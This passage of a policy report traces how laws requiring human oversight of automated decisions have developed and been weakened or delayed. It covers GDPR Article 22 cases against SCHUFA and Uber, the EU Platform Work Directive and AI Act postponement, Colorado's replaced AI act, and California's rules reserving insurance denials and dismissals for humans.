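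Credit scores opened another gap. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. It argued that it made no decisions, since the lender chose whether to offer a loan. The lender could not explain a score that another company had calculated. After a lender turned down a woman's loan application, she asked SCHUFA for details and received her score and a general description of the method. When the data protection authority in Hesse declined to intervene, she went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU Court of Justice.

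In December 2023, the Court ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender can therefore no longer avoid the rules by having an employee sign off on a decision that the score has effectively settled. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, which confirms the third level as the general rule. In February 2025, in an Austrian case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month, it added that companies must explain the procedure they actually applied to a person's data.

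A narrower gap remains. The Court did not define "draws strongly". A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score clearly draws strongly on it, but the answer is much less clear if its officers check payslips and approve 40 of the 100. A credit agency can also try to use one of the exceptions. The German government proposed a law in 2024 to authorise scoring under certain conditions, but the coalition collapsed before parliament passed it.

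### Drivers against Uber and Ola

Ride-hailing drivers were among the first workers to use Article 22 in court. Uber and the Indian company Ola controlled their European drivers' data from the Netherlands, so drivers in Britain sued in Amsterdam. The App Drivers & Couriers Union supported them, as did Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain the data platforms hold about them. Its founder, James Farrar, was one of the drivers who won the British case on Uber drivers' employment rights.

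Several of the claimants had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud and argued that an algorithm had fired them. Uber replied that employees on its risk team had reviewed the cases. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this and rejected the claim. The drivers had more success against Ola, whose system deducted money without human review from their earnings for trips it classified as invalid.

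The drivers appealed, and in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in their favour. It found Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the dismissals was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also applied Article 22 to systems that assigned trips and set fares, and ordered the companies to explain them. Six months later, a court held Uber liable for €584,000 in penalties because it had failed to comply.

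Italy's data protection authority also applied the article in 2021, when it fined Glovo's Italian subsidiary €2.6 million and Deliveroo €2.5 million over how their algorithms managed delivery riders. Among other things, it cited the lack of a proper way to contest automated decisions.

### A decision that only a human may take

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024. It covers the roughly 43 million people in the EU who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), the directive bans firing by algorithm and requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before they introduce automated management systems or change them substantially.

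The strictest provision requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. This is the fourth level of oversight, whereas a driver whom Uber dismissed in 2020 had at most the third. For other significant decisions, such as a refusal to pay, workers can demand written reasons and a human review (the second level). Platforms must also tell workers which automated systems they use (the first level).

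Uber could avoid Article 22 by showing that a person had taken part in the decision, but the directive requires a person to make it. A manager may still follow the software's recommendation without much thought. To prevent this, the directive requires platforms to give the people who oversee their systems the training and authority to override them, and to protect those people from dismissal for doing so. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of automated decisions on workers every two years.

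### Did Article 22 help to cause the directive?

The sequence looks like a ratchet, but it meets Pahle and colleagues' three conditions only if Article 22 also helped to remove a barrier to the directive.

Drivers did face a barrier in that they could not see how platforms made decisions, so they had trouble showing what was wrong with those decisions. The EU faced a barrier too, because its powers over working conditions cover only workers, and platforms classify most of the people who work for them as self-employed. Lawmakers avoided this limit by basing the directive partly on the EU's power to regulate personal data, which is why the directive's rules on algorithms also protect people who really are self-employed. But that power comes from the EU treaties, so the EU would have had it without Article 22.

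The best evidence that Article 22 helped is the Commission's case for the directive. In December 2021 it argued that recent court cases had exposed the limits of the GDPR for people managed by algorithms. It was hard to tell which automated decisions were significant enough to count, and the law gave rights to individuals but not to their unions. By then Uber's drivers had lost their main claim about dismissals. They later won on appeal, but too late to shape the opening positions, since the European Parliament had settled its own two months earlier. Article 22 seems to have contributed through its public failures, which showed lawmakers what a better rule would need.

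Unions could probably have won something without it. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that food couriers were employees, and a year later the government passed the Rider Law, which confirmed their status and set rules on algorithmic transparency, according to EUobserver. Belgium introduced a presumption of employment in 2023, according to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*. Both countries used labour law. The most contested issue in Brussels was also employment status. France's vote against one compromise and abstentions by Germany, Greece and Estonia were enough to block it, according to Eunews (2024), which also described unusually aggressive lobbying. Governments agreed in March 2024 only after negotiators had left most of the criteria for employment status to each member state. *The EU directive on riders and digital workers passes its final hurdle* (De La Feld, 2024) reports that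 only Germany abstained in the final vote that October.

The lobbying may have made it easier to pass strict oversight rules. Companies had good reason to concentrate on employment status, because reclassifying drivers as employees would cost a platform wages, holiday pay and social contributions, while having a manager decide on dismissals costs relatively little.

But the rule about dismissals did not come from labour law alone. Spain required companies to tell workers' representatives how their algorithms worked, but did not require a person to make the decisions. The Commission proposed only a right to human review afterwards, and negotiators later added the requirement that a human decide. That requirement looks like a stricter version of Article 22, written by people who had seen how a company could get around the original. Article 22 therefore passes the test only in part. It provided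 a model and evidence of that model's defects, but most of the political pressure came from unions already fighting over employment status.

Worker Info Exchange comes closest here to being a constituency that data rights created, because its main work is using those rights. But most of the drivers in the Amsterdam cases worked in Britain, which had left the EU, so the new directive did not cover them.

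The directive also does not cover people who work for ordinary employers. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workplaces, including a requirement that humans decide on matters such as dismissal. Such rules would be an example of ratcheting out, but the request does not bind the Commission.

### Four countries out of 27

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to an EUobserver count summarised in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive.

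Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, the day before the deadline, that about half of the late governments were at least debating bills. Human Rights Watch found in late November that eight governments, including Germany's, had not published a draft. It suspects that some governments are waiting for the EU to weaken the directive, as it weakened its corporate sustainability rules earlier that year. Employers' groups are pressing the Commission to change parts of the text. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, also reports that unions have warned that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

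The Commission can take governments that miss a directive's deadline to the EU Court of Justice, but the process is slow and a large country can afford the fines. Germany paid €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. Until national laws change, a driver in Berlin or Paris whose account is closed by an algorithm will usually have to rely on Article 22.

### Looser rules in Britain, and perhaps in the EU

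Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU. In 2021 a government taskforce recommended scrapping Article 22, which it saw as a burden on companies that use AI. The government consulted on the idea, and the great majority of those who addressed it were opposed. Ministers then dropped the plan to remove the right to human review.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the general prohibition. Under its rules on automated decisions, which took effect in February 2026, companies can automate most significant decisions without relying on an exception. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The rule remains at the third level, with exceptions, for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, but has dropped to the second level for other personal data.

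The consultation is a small example of entrenchment. Article 22 had enough defenders to save review on request, but not the requirement that a person take part beforehand. The act is stricter in one respect, because it counts a decision as solely automated unless there was "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature no longer exempts a decision from the rule. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. In December 2025 the Commission renewed its finding that British law protects personal data adequately, so British companies have kept easy access to European data despite the looser rule.

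The Commission had proposed to loosen Article 22 itself a month earlier, in the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several EU laws. Its draft replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which companies may make them. It also addressed a long-standing doubt about when automation is "necessary" for a contract, and therefore lawful. On a strict reading, an insurer whose staff could assess a claim does not need to automate the assessment. Under the Commission's text, automation could be necessary even if a person could make the decision. Many decisions would then move from the third level to the second.

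One critic, AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. Governments were cautious too. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the first draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. A second draft in April 2026 restored some of them. An explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), records that the second draft kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions at the request of several governments. But the draft moved the Commission's interpretation of "necessary" into a recital, an introductory passage that guides courts without binding them. If judges followed it, companies would gain much of the flexibility the Commission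 had wanted.

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks were to start once the European Parliament had agreed on its own position. Article 22 stays as it is until the Council and Parliament adopt a common text.

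### Can people catch the errors?

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, challenged the basis of all these rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that they rely on people to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people are mostly unable to do. He also argued that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm on the grounds that a person will supervise it, then blame that person when the algorithm goes wrong.

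If Green is right, an early oversight rule could prevent a stricter one by offering false reassurance. Uber's risk team provided such reassurance at first, when the District Court accepted its reviews as a reason not to apply Article 22, but two years later the same reviews counted against the company.

Recent experiments mostly support Green's doubts about human reviewers:

- The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair.
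- Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose job candidates with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Participants who had no recommendations chose white and non-white candidates equally often, but those who saw severely biased ones followed them in up to about 90% of cases.
- Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave doctors in Pakistan a chatbot's advice on six medical cases. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who received correct advice. All 44 doctors had been through training in how to use AI.
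- Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave reasoning puzzles to 1,372 people across three experiments. In one of them, access to an AI assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Payment and feedback improved people's answers, but wrong advice still did damage.

The doctors' results are the most worrying for oversight rules, because most of these rules rely on training and authority. But the tasks were simulated, so no real jobs or loans were at stake. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found better results at a real child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. Staff did not know about the fault, but they were still less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, probably because they had other information about the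 family.

That finding offers some hope for review on request. An applicant who contests a refusal gives the reviewer a reason to suspect a mistake and often new evidence, such as a payslip that the system misread. None of the four recent experiments tested review after a complaint. They are closer to the third level, where a person checks a stream of recommendations with no particular reason to doubt any of them. If reviewers do better after a complaint, the second level could correct more errors than the third among people who complain, but it would not help those who don't.

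Others reply that there are reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists several, including having someone to hold responsible, showing respect for the person affected, and slowing the process down. A driver may reasonably want a person to answer for a dismissal even if the algorithm is right more often. This argument is stronger when that person has real responsibility. An employee who approves hundreds of dismissals in a shift offers the driver neither respect nor accuracy, and mainly gives the company someone to blame.

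Green would keep human oversight, but before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The Platform Work Directive takes a small step in this direction with its evaluations every two years, but platforms carry these out themselves, on systems they already use.

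## The postponed oversight duties of the EU and Colorado

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use these systems must assign someone to oversee them. For uses such as hiring and lending, both duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier another law postponed them to December 2027. Colorado also passed an AI act in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it before it took effect. A rule that has not taken effect can already have opponents, but it cannot yet win supporters by benefiting them, as Germany's feed-in tariff did by paying them.

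### What makers and users must do

The act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts.

Article 14 applies to the maker, or provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must make it possible for the person overseeing the system to:

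- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular case
- halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must suspend the system if it has reason to think that normal use creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system. Deployers of Annex III systems must tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them.

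The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this check on the grounds that it is disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely users of the technology, so the exemption could remove much of the protection.

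| Duty | Level of oversight |
|---|---|
| Tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them | 1 |
| Give a trained person the power to override or stop the system | Outside the scale |
| Have two people confirm a biometric match before acting on it | 3, with exceptions |
| Take no adverse police decision based solely on a biometric match in recorded material | 3 |

The general duty does not fit the scale because it requires a person to oversee the system, while the four levels concern individual decisions. A bank could comply by having a trained employee monitor its loan software, with authority to reverse any refusal. Most refusals would still go out without anyone reading the file. The woman who wanted a car loan would receive a notice, but she would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR for a human review.

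The act narrows the gap that the word "solely" leaves in Article 22. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a hiring tool can count as high-risk even if a person formally makes the final choice. But nominal oversight remains likely. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies tend to assume an organisational chart proves they have oversight.

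### Sixteen more months

The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, in the same package that would loosen Article 22. Under the proposal, the duties would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards or other guidance were ready, or twelve months after for Annex I, and at the latest by a fixed date for each group. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the fixed dates but dropped the requirement for the Commission's confirmation. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

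| Systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III (hiring, credit, policing) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Annex I (medical devices, lifts) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

According to the preamble, the duties were postponed because standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Standards turn a general duty into technical specifications, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Some of the governments that approved the delay had helped to cause it. Many governments had missed an August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the act, the head of the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, told Euronews (2025).

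Businesses wanted more time but disagreed about how much. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) reports that telecoms companies asked for a full year after the standards were ready. The technology association CCIA Europe preferred the fixed dates that eventually passed. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, was concerned about the delay, and civil society groups and trade unions had asked the Commission not to reopen the act. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered its amendments technical.

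The delay also permanently enlarges the group of exempt systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. If even one unit is sold before the deadline, every later unit of the same model is exempt too. An employer could therefore start using a hiring tool in 2029 with no oversight duties under the act, if its maker first sold that model by November 2027 and has not significantly redesigned it. AI products change faster than the old power plants that kept similar exemptions, so this exemption may end sooner, depending on which updates regulators treat as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

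### New prohibitions in the same law

The Omnibus also prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Both prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026. A company can break the law without intending its product for these purposes if such images are a foreseeable result and its safeguards are inadequate. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

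Lawmakers could easily add the new bans to the act's existing list of banned practices, which has been in force since February 2025. That could make the bans a modest case of ratcheting out, but the harm they address probably mattered more. "Nudification" apps had victims before the law changed, whereas postponing the oversight duties took away no right that anyone was already using. The bans also don't restrict delegation, because they cover what AI systems may produce rather than which decisions they may make.

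### Colorado's act, delayed and then replaced

Colorado's 2024 act covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Most other broad state laws on AI regulate the developers of the most advanced models, but this one also regulated the companies that used AI to make such decisions (deployers). Both groups had a duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. People affected by a decision would receive notice (the first level). They could also correct wrong data and appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible (the second level).

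Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts what followed. Legislators failed to agree in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session they agreed only to move the date to June 2026. A working group of lawmakers and officials then tried to reach an agreement. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the act about six weeks before it was due to take effect.

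| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Those that are a "substantial factor" in a decision | Those that "materially influence" a decision |
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments and risk-management programmes | Yes | No |
| Notice and correction of data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of adverse decisions | Yes, where technically feasible | Yes |
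| Starting date | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

EPIC, an American privacy group, criticises the loss of safety and testing requirements in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). But human review survived at the second level, as it did in Britain. Consumer advocates plausibly saved it. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) describes their several years of negotiation with business. The people the review would protect had never used it, so they cannot have saved it. Review after a complaint may also have been one of the cheaper duties for companies to accept.

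Colorado's draft rules might make human review harder to fake. Under the August 2026 version, the state would presume that an AI system's score influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the score and the outcome matched it. Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) notes that a company could need to keep evidence that a person exercised independent judgement. An officer who approved hundreds of refusals in a shift would have trouble producing that evidence.

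Business groups were still pressing for changes at a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for a narrower presumption and at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules. Enforcement also depends on a federal lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). So the replacement could be delayed too.

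### Costs before benefits

Companies can estimate what a rule will cost as soon as they read the bill, because they know roughly how many reviewers they would have to hire and which records they would have to keep. In October 2025, ten months before the EU duties were due to take effect, the European AI Forum asked for a delay of 12 to 24 months on behalf of AI companies in its *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025). In Colorado, many in the technology industry warned that the 2024 act would drive companies away.

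Most of the people who would benefit do not yet know it. If lenders in Colorado used AI to refuse 100,000 applications a year, 3% of the applicants appealed, and one appeal in five succeeded, 600 people a year would have a personal reason to defend the right to appeal. If the act had taken effect in February 2026, there would be about 550 of them by January 2027. Most would never contact a legislator, but a few might testify at a hearing, and consumer groups could tell their stories. Uber's drivers could challenge their dismissals in court in Amsterdam because Article 22 of the GDPR already applied.

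A delay therefore favours opponents, who lose nothing by waiting and can use the time to ask for further changes. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry association, urged the EU to postpone the duties quickly and then review the act's "structural issues". A law is also easier to change before its duties take effect, because the change takes nothing away from anyone. In Levin and colleagues' terms, such a law has very little immediate stickiness.

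Existing organisations can partly make up for the missing beneficiaries. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that they themselves had judged not to be high-risk, and to shift the duty to promote AI literacy from companies to governments. BEUC, Europe's data protection authorities and a doctors' association objected to both. The final law kept a shorter registration and a weaker literacy duty for companies. It also left the wording of Article 14 unchanged, so postponement does not always lead to repeal.

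The delay may not have caused the repeal in Colorado. Governor Polis had wanted changes since the day he signed the act, and the Trump administration was trying to override state AI laws. The same opposition could have produced both the delay and the replacement. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) cites the EU's agreement to postpone its act as a sign of the concerns that prompted Colorado to set up a committee. But the EU reached that agreement in the month Polis signed the new law, after the committee had finished its work.

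### Companies that had already invested

Some companies did stand to lose from delay. Certification bodies, which test products against EU law, had begun preparing for the AI Act before its high-risk duties applied. If investment alone were enough to make companies defend a policy, these bodies should have fought the postponement.

BSI (2026), a large British certification company, made only part of that argument. It wrote that it was "already investing" in AI expertise and that prolonged uncertainty would discourage such investment. It opposed any delay that depended on when standards were ready, but accepted a short one with fixed dates. It got those dates, but CCIA Europe had asked for them too, so BSI's influence is hard to judge. BSI also defended its own role by asking the EU to let certifiers keep testing the data used to train AI in regulated products.

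This constituency has more reason to defend certification than human oversight. Of the systems in Annex III, the act sends only biometric ones to outside certifiers, while providers of hiring and credit software assess their own products. A certifier would gain little from a rule requiring a loan officer to approve every refusal. Lawyers and compliance consultants have a broader interest in AI regulation, but less reason to defend any particular version of it, because clients also need advice when a law changes.

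### The case for delay

A rule that starts too early can make later rules harder to adopt. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) argues that the AI Act must be credible and workable, and that companies could not realistically comply without standards, guidance and authorities in place. If the duties had begun in August 2026, regulators in some countries would have had to choose between ignoring violations and punishing companies that had misjudged what the rules required. Either choice would have given opponents of stricter rules a good example to cite against them.

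This argument is strongest when the obstacle is temporary and lawmakers use the time to remove it. The EU set fixed dates, but nothing guarantees that the standards will be ready by then. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and criticizes the Omnibus for postponing them without fixing this. BSI points out that the standards are voluntary, so the duties could apply without them.

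Some duties hardly needed standards. An employer can tell job applicants that it uses AI to rank them, and it can name a trained person to oversee the ranking, although that person will do the job better if the provider has built the right controls. The EU could have started these duties on time and postponed the technical ones. Crenshaw suggested a similar fallback for Colorado, with staged dates that put meaningful human review first. People would then start getting reviews while companies were still preparing for the rest of the law.

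## US rules that a human must decide insurance denials and dismissals

The oversight duties that the EU and Colorado postponed had few beneficiaries ready to defend them, whereas two California laws had powerful supporters from the start. In 2024, the state's doctors won a law that allows only licensed professionals to refuse care as medically unnecessary. In 2026, its unions won a law that bars employers from letting software alone decide a dismissal.

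Doctors and unions were lobbying in Sacramento long before anyone proposed these laws. For sequencing, it matters whether a rule creates new supporters or is backed by existing groups, which would have pressed for something stricter anyway. The German feed-in tariff created supporters, because many solar installers would have had no business without it. An old organisation can still count as partly new support if a rule brings it members, money or aims it did not have before.

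### Who may refuse treatment

American health insurers check whether treatment is medically necessary before approving it (prior authorisation), during it, or afterwards. In 2024 they denied about a quarter of claims in California, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). Governor Newsom signed SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025.

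The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) forbids any AI system, algorithm or other software tool to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. It applies the fourth level of oversight by reserving those decisions for a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

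AI can still sort requests, summarise records and recommend a decision, provided it uses the patient's own clinical information and not only data about groups. The ban does not mention approvals, so an insurer can probably let software approve a request without anyone looking at it. The ban also does not cover refusals on other grounds, such as a plan's exclusion of cosmetic surgery.

State regulators can inspect the software, must check compliance when they survey each health plan, and can penalize each failure. A wilful violation by a health plan is a crime. When an insurer refuses care, it must give the treating doctor the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible.

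California law already gave licensed professionals the power to refuse care as unnecessary, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 1120. The bill stated explicitly that software could not take their place, and it added conditions on the software itself. State insurance law also does not apply to health plans in which employers pay workers' medical bills directly, and most Americans with health cover through a job belong to such a plan.

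### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A licensed doctor can deny a claim without considering it. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published internal records from Cigna, one of the largest American insurers. Over two months in 2022, its doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims through a system called PXDX, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software checked each patient's diagnosis against a list of tests that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis, and doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening a file. One former Cigna doctor said 50 refusals took ten seconds.

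Many states already required a company doctor to review such refusals, so this was nominal oversight on a very large scale. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX sped up payment for routine tests, and that the reviews happened after treatment, so nobody went without care. It also says that PXDX does not use AI, according to Healthcare Dive. That defence would fail under SB 1120, which covers any software tool.

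The cost of a proper review helps explain what Cigna did. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests themselves. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the PXDX list would let it refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. If a proper review had cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than paying them. A rule that ensured proper review would therefore end many small refusals, which gives insurers a strong reason to keep reviews nominal.

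Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX refusal. One patient, a physician, appealed Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and the patient won only when an outside reviewer examined his records, seven months after the test.

The courts have been slow to settle whether Cigna broke any rules. Patients sued in 2023, and a federal judge let part of the case go ahead in 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to the *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corp Joint Stipulation* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* explains that in similar cases against other insurers, some companies deny that an algorithm handled the claims at all, which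 patients can rarely disprove.

### Would the newer laws prevent it?

SB 1120 sets maximum times for a review, five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one, but no minimum. These deadlines put reviewers under pressure to hurry. A doctor who refuses care without opening the file breaks the law, which requires the doctor to consider the patient's history. But the insurer may employ the doctor, and it does not have to record what the doctor read or for how long. Regulators would find it much harder to catch a doctor who opened every file for twenty seconds.

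At least four other states passed laws on the same subject in 2025.

| Law | In force | Use of software in refusals | Main safeguard against nominal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | May advise, but may not deny, delay or modify care | Reviewer must consider the patient's history and circumstances |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | May not make a refusal, even in part | Regulator can audit the software at any time |
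| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | May advise, but may not deny, delay or modify care | Insurers must report whether they used AI in refusals |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | May not be the sole basis for a refusal | Insurers must disclose that they use AI |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | May advise | A medical director must review each refusal individually, using independent judgement |

Nebraska's law is the weakest, since the phrase "sole basis" leaves the same gap as "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR. Texas has the strictest wording, although an insurer could still argue that its software only organised the file. Arizona's law responds most directly to what happened at Cigna, because signing refusals in batches is not individual review. Its "independent judgement" requirement means that the medical director must not simply adopt someone else's recommendation, though the director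 need not be independent of the insurer. None of the five laws sets a minimum time for the review.

### Medicare's trial

Medicare, the federal health programme for older and some disabled Americans, has a similar rule about who decides but uses it for a different purpose. Traditional Medicare seldom required prior authorisation, but in January 2026 it began a trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In the trial, private companies use AI to help screen requests for treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as nerve stimulators and some knee operations. A licensed clinician must make the final decision to refuse a request.

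Medicare pays these companies a share of the money they save it, adjusted for the quality of their work. A company therefore has a financial reason to employ clinicians who agree with software that recommends refusal. The new laws in Texas and Arizona do not apply, because states do not regulate traditional Medicare.

California's requirement that a human make the decision restricted software that insurers were already using. Medicare's requirement came with an expansion of AI into decisions that mostly had not been reviewed in advance, and officials cited the clinicians' role to reassure critics. The Medicare case is close to Ben Green's worry that promising human oversight makes it easier to adopt a doubtful algorithm.

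### Doctors as sponsors

The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, which in California means it proposed the bill and campaigned for it. According to a California Senate release, the association represented about 50,000 physicians, and the bill had no opposition when it left the state Senate. Much of the bill restated existing duties, which makes the lack of opposition less surprising.

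This is more than a profession defending its own jobs. Doctors also signed Cigna's refusals, but most doctors treat patients, and they lose time and income when an insurer refuses what they have ordered. They gain from any rule that makes refusals slower and more expensive. Every state has doctors with this interest and a medical association to pursue it, and Arizona's association supported HB 2175.

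California's law gave other states a text to copy. Senator Mike Moore's *An Act relative to the use of artificial intelligence* describes a Massachusetts bill as "modeled after a California law". This could become a case of ratcheting out, since a ready-made text saves legislators work. But doctors elsewhere already had reasons to campaign and had long been doing so, and the text gave them a better tool.

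### From one "No Robo Bosses" bill to the next

Unions had a harder fight because employers opposed them throughout. In 2025, California adopted two sets of rules on automated decisions at work. The first, from the Civil Rights Council, took effect that October, confirming that discrimination law applies to automated tools and requiring employers to keep the related records for four years. The second, from the state's privacy agency, covers software that replaces human judgement in important decisions, including dismissals. Starting in January 2027, larger businesses must give notice of such software and let people either opt out or appeal to a human, which puts the rule at about the second level.

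Unions wanted stricter rules, and in September 2025 SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", passed the Senate by 28 votes to 9 and the Assembly by 45 to 17 (Law360, *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*). Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it would require notices about "even the most innocuous tools" and would stop employers from relying on customer ratings to reward good workers. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he also wanted to see how well the privacy agency's rules worked before he approved a new law. The agency's weaker rules, which were supposed to come first in a sequence, therefore gave him a reason to reject the stricter bill.

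The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, promised to work with the governor's office on another version. Newsom signed that version, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The table compares the vetoed text, from the California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025), with the signed text, from CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). "Deactivation" means closing an app worker's account.

| Clause | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
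|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | 30 days for workers; notice to job applicants too | None |
| Customer ratings | Not as the only or main input | No such limit |
| Relying solely on software | Banned for discipline, dismissal and deactivation | Banned for discipline and dismissal |
| Relying primarily on software | A person reviews the output and gathers any other relevant information | A person corroborates the decision, using the tool's own data or other information |
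| Output that the reviewer cannot confirm | No rule | Employer may not use it |
| Access to personal data | A copy of the past 12 months' data | A description of the data |
| Notice after the decision | States that the employer used software | States that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the output |
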